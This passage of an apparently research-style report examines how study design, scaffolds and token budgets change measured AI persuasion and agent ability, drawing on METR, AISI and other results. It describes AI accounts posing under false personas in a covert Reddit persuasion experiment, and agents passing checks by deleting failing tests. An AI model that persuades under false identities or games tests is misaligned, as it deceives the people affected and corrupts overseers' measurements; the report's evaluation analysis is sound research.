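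The Zurich researchers also elicited more from their models. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies and another model picked one in a knockout tournament. The original posters had asked others to challenge their views, so they may have been easier to persuade than OpenAI's evaluators were to impress. The comparison with human commenters is also imperfect, because they chose where to reply, while the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, leaving 478.

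The Zurich researchers also used false identities, which the experiment with fabricated information did not test. Besides the trauma counselor, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A personal story from someone with relevant experience may persuade people in ways that a list of facts can't. The Zurich researchers had no condition without these personas, so how much they added is unknown.

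The Zurich result is good evidence that AI replies could do very well on the forum by combining several techniques and false identities. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's test underestimated GPT-4o's ability by 20 percentiles. This doesn't undermine Linch's broader argument, which rests mainly on what researchers are not allowed to try. Linch also doubts that current models persuade as well as professionals in the real world, and places them somewhere between the typical person and the typical professional overall.

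### Ethical limits on testing

The reaction to the Zurich experiment shows where those limits are. The people who received the replies had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers' ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen.

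The university formally warned the lead researcher but said that the risks were minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. Few universities are likely to approve a repeat of the experiment, so the best evidence on covert persuasion may remain an unpublished draft that doesn't control for its main confounds.

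Informed consent solves only some of the problem. Both teams led by Hackenburg obtained it, along with ethics approval, but people who know they are in a study may be more attentive or more suspicious than usual. An experiment testing whether an AI could talk people into violence or self-harm would injure its participants if the AI succeeded. Researchers can correct false beliefs afterwards, as in the conspiracy study, but a correction may not work for everyone.

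Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released their numerical results but only 24 example transcripts. An AI Security Institute policy prevents them from sharing the rest, partly because anyone could use conversations labeled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. The precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outside researchers from using the data to check how much additional training would increase persuasiveness.

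### Whether the gap has narrowed

The 2025 experiments give a rough idea of how much persuasive effect each improvement in a study's design can recover:

| Change in design | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, for developers' own models | 0.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

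If these gains are additive, a study that used short messages and a basic prompt would have missed six to seven points. The 2026 experiments used conversation and the information prompt, so a reward model and personal data might have added only about one more point. The gap in the best published studies has narrowed considerably, measured against the techniques researchers had tested by 2025.

A trend drawn through both kinds of study will therefore overstate how fast persuasion has improved. GPT-4o's single messages had an effect of 6.1 points in the 2025 experiments, and the AI systems of 2026 averaged 13.9. Conversation and better prompting could account for about five points of that 7.8-point increase. The rest may reflect longer conversations and a different set of issues, as well as better models.

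The gap between measured persuasion and what stronger elicitation could produce is of unknown size. The reward model in the 2025 experiments was built on GPT-4o, and the researchers tested it on models that are now at least a year and a half old. A campaign could train a current model on its own conversations, let it search for evidence and have it return to the same people for months under a false name. Newer models may benefit more from these methods than older ones. If so, this gap has been growing while the gap that researchers can measure has shrunk.

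## How scaffolds and tools change measured agent ability

Every agent score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so better scaffolds could raise measured time horizons even if the models stayed the same. The size of this effect on the trend depends on how much a model's score changes when only the scaffold is different.

### Four scaffolds on one small task

Suppose an agent has to find and fix a bug in a shop's program that adds up sales by month. A loop stops a day early, so the total for January is too low and one of the program's tests fails.

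ReAct, a very simple scaffold, alternates between actions and results. To fix a bug in a loop, for example, the model sends a command to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns the error message. The model then requests the file, finds the loop, changes one number and reruns the tests. When they pass, it submits the work.

Triframe, METR's own scaffold, adds three stages before each action. First, one call to the model gives advice, such as running the tests before changing anything. Several parallel calls then propose actions, such as running the tests or rewriting the whole function. Further calls rate these proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

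OpenAI's Codex is a loop like ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar main loop, but the model can also start subagents, separate runs with a narrower job. The model might use one to find every other part of the program that relies on the monthly totals. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

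All four would almost certainly fix this bug. The design is more likely to matter on a task with hundreds of steps, where one bad early step can spoil all the later ones.

### METR's comparison with commercial products

METR measures most time horizons with the ReAct or Triframe scaffold. Critics argue that this understates what users get, because much of the improvement programmers noticed in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than the models inside them. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with its existing horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

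METR used bootstrap samples to check how much the differences between scaffolds depended on the particular tasks in the set. To make each sample, an analyst draws tasks at random from the original set, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some tasks can therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates both scaffolds' horizons on each sample and records which scaffold has the longer one.

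Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equal. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, which would normally require a share above 97.5% or below 2.5%. If the difference between the horizons is roughly normal across samples, 14.5% puts Codex about 1.1 standard errors behind Triframe, which is weak evidence that Codex did worse.

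The transcripts suggest some reasons the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report to a user who wasn't there, sometimes offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited queries, it repeatedly used up most of them with a script that didn't print the answers.

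METR replies to its critics that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, while METR's tasks allow no human input. The critics may therefore be right about everyday use even if METR's chart is accurate for agents working alone.

The comparison does not rule out a meaningful difference. METR describes its setup of both products as rough and thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could help moderately. It also tested the general GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may be better suited to Codex, though the researcher doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. At the current rate of progress, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. However, METR's earlier tests of the products with three other models also found no major improvement, and giving Claude Code a larger token budget barely changed its result.

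### Larger differences on other benchmarks

The same model did benefit from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Assuming the usual slope of METR's success curves, on which the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, that rise corresponds to 0.6 doublings, or a horizon about 1.6 times as long. METR's comparison may have been too imprecise to detect a gain of that size.

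Other estimates vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and of nearly 48 points for a single model on a 50-task version. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds and found differences of only 0 to 8 points. Token use per solved task varied much more, by a factor of up to 40. On investment banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) also found a modest effect on quality, and no scaffold was best for both of the models tested.

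Small samples probably explain some of the largest swings. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points, or four tasks, on a set of 15 customer-service tasks. But repeating one run with the same settings also moved the score by 13 points, or two tasks.

A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. For its main set of nine benchmarks, it estimated how consistently two scaffolds would rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. Adding tasks hardly helps when the scaffold is the main source of uncertainty. Even unlimited tasks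 of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Scaffolds distort the slope of a trend only if stronger models gain more or less from them than weaker ones do. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. The study tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds.

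One scaffold was ReAct. In another, a planner drafts the next steps, an actor carries them out and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the last, the model writes a full plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then executes it. Only these two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so the table gives the gap between them separately. It leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted:

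| Model | Level 1: all scaffolds | Level 1: same tools | Level 2: all scaffolds | Level 2: same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Each gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap. It got 56% of Level 2 attempts right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Among Anthropic's models, stronger models had smaller gaps at Level 1 but not at Level 2. Starace concludes that elicitation gaps will not necessarily shrink as models improve. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on hard questions than on easy ones. Alternatively, strong models may have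 scored so well at Level 1 that a better scaffold could add little.

The unequal tools are another possible explanation. ReAct came with a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing only the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, reduces Opus 4.7's Level 2 gap from 28 points to 1 and Sonnet 4.6's from 22 to 3, but leaves Haiku 4.5's at 26. Much of Opus 4.7's 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools. In this comparison, the gap does shrink as Anthropic's models get stronger, although Gemini's 11-point gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to the scaffold. ReAct also averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with nine and six for the other two, possibly because browsing takes more steps than searching.

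Some of the smallest gaps are probably noise, because the best of three scores is usually above the worst even when the scaffold makes no difference. Judging by Starace's confidence intervals for GPT-5.5, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points.

Starace also switched off reasoning in every model to control costs. Models that reason before they act may need less planning from a scaffold, so the gaps could differ in normal use. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish, all with Anthropic models. Most failed because Anthropic's system returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which happened only in the planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong halves Opus 4.7's Level 2 gap to 14 points.

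### The old gap on SWE-bench

Scaffolds once made a large difference in programming. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor. With this scaffold, the model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds often used extra computing and had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying, so their scores partly reflected preparation for this benchmark.

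Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, their two forecasts were only 11 points apart. The researchers suggest this was because far fewer people had tried to improve scaffolds for Cybench, so a small known gap may only mean that little work has gone into finding better scaffolds.

Simple scaffolds then did much better than forecast. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench describes this scaffold as a simple ReAct loop with only a command line. Developers' own scaffolds added only two to four points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was solving 97% of the problems with mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold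 could add at most three points (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

With the same conversion as before, the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals about two doublings, and a four-point gap for Opus 4.5 equals about 0.4. Testing every model in a simple scaffold would therefore have overstated the models' progress by about 1.6 doublings over little more than a year, because the gap shrank by that much. METR's trend probably contains less of this error. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study, though it put less work into the other models.

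Changing the scaffold partway through a series of results can also look like progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, and its default chart shows only results from version 2 of the test onward. METR switched to different evaluation software when it enlarged its task suite in January, so its new estimates reflect both changes.

### Stronger models, better scaffolds and agent training

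The rise in coding scores since 2024 comes mostly from better models. With the scaffold held fixed, scores rose from 49.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 73.2% (Opus 4) in SWE-agent with tools, and from 52.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 76.8% (Opus 4.5) in mini-SWE-agent. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, scores across three scaffolds running Opus 4 or 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and more complex scaffolds are not reliably better.

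Recent attempts to improve scaffolds automatically have produced small gains at best. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), an algorithm revised a scaffold using 45 command-line tasks, and the researchers picked the version that did best on another ten. That version did not significantly beat the original on 34 new tasks, though a test that small would detect only a large gain. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%, so at least some improvements carry over to other models.

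Developers also train models to act inside scaffolds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Laguna coding models with reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that customers use. But this can make a model dependent on one scaffold. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that such a model may write commands in the wrong format in other scaffolds, do worse when the record of earlier steps has a different layout, or fail to plan without the scaffold's reminders.

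*OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives an idea of how much of the benefit of training in one scaffold carries over to others. Training a small open-weight model in one scaffold raised its score there from 32.5% to 46.0%. Its scores in two scaffolds it had not seen in training rose from 11.4% to 14.7% and from 12.2% to 16.8%. These gains are smaller in percentage points, but they started from lower scores. In log-odds, the scale METR's curves use, they are between half and two-thirds of the gain in the original scaffold.

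This kind of training makes it harder to distinguish a stronger model from a better scaffold. The elaborate scaffolds of 2024 had to supply planning, testing and retrying, which a model can now learn to do without them. That would explain why a bare loop works so well today, although none of these reports tests the idea directly. How much of the gain counts as growth in latent ability depends on the level of elicitation assumed, as with the two versions of GPT-4o.

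### Where progress has accelerated

The timing of recent progress also suggests that scaffolds are not the main cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several growth curves to earlier data on four measures of progress and checks how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures have accelerated: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics scores and Epoch AI's general capability index. The best explanation was that performance jumped when reasoning models arrived, and that these models, which write out their thinking before they answer, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, so Epoch AI can't separate the causes.

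The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained their models for such a restricted setting. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in the rate of progress.

The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in areas where answers are harder to check. Persuasion is one of those areas. The faster growth in time horizons could therefore be real but specific to tasks like programming and mathematics. It would not by itself show that tests underestimate persuasion more than agent ability.

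### Cheating and refusals

An agent can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. In the sales program, it could delete the failing test instead of fixing the bug. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 40. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success, a difference of about 0.7 doublings on METR's curves. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a measure of useful work, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those 10 tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Testers could find out by closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks. If newer models cheat more often than older ones,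 the scoring rule also affects the slope of the trend across models.

Faulty scoring can also lower a score. When METR compared its scaffolds with Codex and Claude Code, it found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR corrected these errors after reading transcripts of tasks on which the two products had done much worse than its scaffolds.

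Safeguards can also stop an agent partway through a task. In the GAIA study, a content filter ended 28 attempts, all on the same two questions. Starace's main analysis counts blocked attempts as wrong, which lowered the score of any model-scaffold combination by about one point at most. Refusals could matter more in METR's suite, which includes cybersecurity tasks, but most of its tasks are ordinary software and machine learning problems, so safety training probably lowers time horizons only slightly.

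## How inference compute changes measured agent ability

An agent can fail a task simply because it runs out of tokens, which testers limit mainly to control costs. The limit can lower the agent's score, much as limits on speed and message length lowered the AI's score in the persuasion experiments. Raising the token limit can therefore lengthen a model's measured time horizon without any change to the model or its scaffold.

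### Ways to use more computing

The simplest way to increase inference compute is to allow more tokens. Suppose an agent needs 2 million tokens to find a fault in a program and another 3 million to repair it. The agent scores zero with a budget of 4 million tokens and succeeds with 5 million.

A long run can also fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Many scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes. A poor summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as which repairs it has already tried.

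Testers can also allow several attempts. In serial attempts, the agent submits an answer, then revises it or tries something else in the same run. In parallel attempts, the agent starts over each time, and testers count the task as solved if any run succeeds. More runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but if ten runs split one token budget equally, each gets only a tenth of the tokens, which may be too few for a long task.

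Finally, testers can tell the agent whether each answer is correct, so that it keeps looking only after a wrong answer.

### Reading a curve of success against tokens

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks once each and solves three, after 500,000, 3 million and 9 million tokens. Its score is 25% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% with 5 million and 75% with 10 million. Testers plot these scores as a curve, usually with tokens on a logarithmic axis.

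If an agent's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model could do with more tokens. If the score has leveled off, more tokens probably won't help with that scaffold, though another method might.

Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by working out what the score would have been if they had stopped each run earlier. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, calls this the most credible kind of comparison because the model, the tasks and the runs are the same. But the curve can understate how well an agent would score on a small budget, because an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked faster.

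### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The largest test of these methods comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) reports results for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple ReAct scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per run. A separate model ended a run if the agent kept giving the same answer.

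Each model made ten runs at every task. In five, the agent learned whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, and the researchers compared the scores with those at the budgets that other testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
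|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. The researchers estimated typical budgets from other testers' time and turn limits, and the table uses the top of each range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so 11.7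 points is between one and two problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, in which agents always learned whether they had succeeded. In the first, ten models attempted 71 hacking challenges with a budget of 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint report by AISI and the security company Irregular, states that about 8% of these challenges were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens, and none completed it with fewer than 30 million.

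### Where the curves flattened

The researchers counted a curve as flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and so were all ten on the hacking challenges. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the typical 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models flattened somewhere between the typical budget and the largest one.

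On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have stopped improving because it could get no further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, because it had already completed most of the steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of the same test and a similar one, also found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of tokens, without flattening.

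The rule for calling a curve flat is very sensitive to small numbers of successes. Each TerminalBench curve represents 430 runs, but it counts as still rising if just two of them succeed in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, one success is enough. The two oldest models flattened earlier on FrontierMath than the newer ones, but that difference could depend on one or two lucky runs.

More tokens don't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench's hacking challenges rose with the budget, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher.

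### Repeated attempts and feedback

Further submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The last column of this table shows a separate comparison, in which the researchers divided one run's budget among ten independent runs:

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run (points) |
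|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Ten short runs helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent can produce a complete answer quickly. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the largest budgets, because each run needs many tokens to make progress.

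Long runs can also become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied open-ended tasks, in which a solution can keep getting better. Agents improved quickly at first, then slowed so much that spending the same tokens on independent attempts would have worked better. Past human contestants progressed faster and faster as they continued.

### Feedback that users would have

Some of these gains would not be available in ordinary use. A hacker knows whether an attack has worked, and a mathematician can sometimes have a computer check a proof. A programmer can usually run some tests, though not necessarily the ones a benchmark uses for grading. But someone who asks a hard question about ancient history has no one to tell them that the answer is wrong and the model should try again. The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore weak evidence of what a user would gain.

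Even the runs without feedback benefited from the answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, although the agent did not know which one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A small trial suggested that another model could often pick out the best answer, which would let users recover some of the lost gain.

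The same problem affects parallel attempts, which help a user only if there is a way to tell which run succeeded.

### Whether newer models gain more

Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in this comparison and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks. On the hacking challenges, the newer model's score also rose more per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks, in almost every pair of models.

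The evidence is weaker on the other benchmarks. On each of TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the newer model improved faster in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. If release date made no difference, a pattern at least that strong in either direction would appear about 14% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench showed little or no pattern.

Parallel attempts showed the opposite trend. Newer models tended to gain less from ten short runs on all five main benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones. Whether the elicitation gap is growing therefore depends on how testers would spend the extra tokens. A low-budget test probably understates a new model's ability more than an old one's when compared with longer runs, but may understate it less when compared with repeated short runs.

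AISI has estimated the size of the first effect for cybersecurity. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about two hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

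At the middle of that last range, a trend 60% steeper would widen the gap by about 2.8 doublings a year. That equals the current gap, so there would have been almost no gap a year ago. This roughly fits AISI's report with Irregular, in which extra budget rarely changed cybersecurity results until late 2025.

The 60% figure may still be too high. AISI seems to have estimated the low-budget horizons by cutting long runs short, which can make small budgets look worse than they are. In a separate AISI analysis with an actual limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours. That result is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of two hours. The 14-hour estimate is also longer than any task in the set.

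### Fixed and rising budgets

The choice of budget can make agent growth look either too slow or too fast. Take three invented models, each of which can use extra tokens better than the last:

| Budget (tokens) | First model | Second model | Third model | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million for all | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 doublings |
| 32 million for all | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 4 doublings |
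| 2, 8, then 32 million | 1 hour | 4 hours | 32 hours | 5 doublings |

If latent ability means the horizon at 32 million tokens, the true growth is four doublings. If every model gets 2 million tokens, the gap between measured and latent ability widens from one doubling to three, so measured growth is only half the true growth. If testers instead raise the budget with each generation, the gap closes and the trend shows one doubling too many, because the first model could already have reached two hours with enough tokens.

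Testers can still give newer models more tokens without distorting the trend, provided they gave older models enough to stop improving. If the first model had stopped improving at 2 million tokens and the second at 8 million, giving them 32 million would not have changed their scores, and all three models' scores would have been accurate.

Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking challenges, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task eight times as long would need about four to eight times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and as a model improves, its time horizon depends increasingly on those tasks.

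### METR's token-budget check

METR tries to avoid this problem by giving each model enough tokens for its performance to level off. When METR compared its scaffolds with commercial products, Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off within its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

This is compatible with AISI's results. On AISI's software benchmarks, too, most of the gain came at smaller budgets, and going from 16 million tokens to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added almost nothing. An agent can also stop long before its budget runs out. On SWE-Bench Pro, over 90% of unsolved runs ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. METR's agents may also have stopped early, since METR thought that prompting them not to give up early might help. AISI's scaffold, by contrast, prompted the agent after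 each submission to refine its answer or try another approach.

METR's check is good evidence that an 8-million-token budget did not limit Opus 4.5 very much, although a modest gain could have gone unnoticed because time horizon estimates are imprecise. The check covered only that model, so it doesn't show that the same budget would be enough for a model with a horizon several times longer.

### Whether an expensive success should count

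A larger budget could also make an agent more expensive than a person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that part of METR's trend may come from unsustainable spending. Ord divided the cost at which a model reaches a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same hourly rate as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

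These figures are probably too high. Ord notes that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of an older model. The costs on METR's chart also seem to be spending limits rather than what agents spent, and most runs finish well below the limit. In AISI's hacking challenges, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive just under $60. David Rein of METR told Filan that running an agent up to METR's usual limit of about 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert to do its longer tasks.

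Cost per success, which Irregular proposed, is a better measure for comparing agents with human labor. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent's runs cost $8 on average and succeed 20% of the time, or $40 per success. With a larger budget, they cost $30 and succeed 50% of the time, or $60 per success. The larger budget costs more per success, but it solves more tasks and is still half the price of a person who would charge $120 for the same task. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the results, which could be considerable where a program can't do it.

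Expensive successes therefore seem worth counting as ability when they cost no more than the human work they would replace. An expert paid $120 an hour would cost $2,400 for the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run for that test, so an attacker could pay for about 30 runs with the same money. A success that cost more than the expert would matter less for employment, but it could still matter for security, because some attackers can't hire the experts they need.

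### Comparing models at matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score, along with the rules for attempts and feedback. To track progress, they recommend testing every model generation under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. Testing every generation at the same low budget is not enough, as the first row of the invented table shows.

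Testers rarely publish enough information for others to make this comparison. Of the 61 earlier sources the researchers reviewed, 42 did not give a token limit and 34 did not give the number of runs per task.

Equal token use can also cost different amounts, because prices vary by model and cached text is often cheaper to process. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that token use and dollar cost had different relationships with accuracy, and reported both. Equal token budgets suit questions about how models use compute, while equal spending is more relevant to what a user could get for a given price.

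Running every old model with a large token budget would be expensive, and some are no longer available. Testers can reduce this problem by running each new model with a large budget while it is still available, and later estimating how it would have done with fewer tokens.

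## Whether the comparison is biased in a predictable direction

Unequal gaps could also arise because developers choose how much work to put into eliciting each ability. If a company tests hacking with its best scaffold and persuasion with a simple word game, the persuasion score will probably understate the model's ability more than the hacking score does, even if safety training has no effect.

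### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and explain how they would respond. An early version of OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

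OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would deal with it in other ways, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning. The decision was about how much harm persuasion could do, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's models were bad at persuasion.

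OpenAI says it elicits tracked abilities using a model's highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It makes no such commitment for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, even for tracked abilities. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

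OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The document also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. OpenAI has defined levels of risk for those three but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

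In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in the then-unreleased Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not have made a similar decision about persuasion, because there was no defined persuasion threshold.

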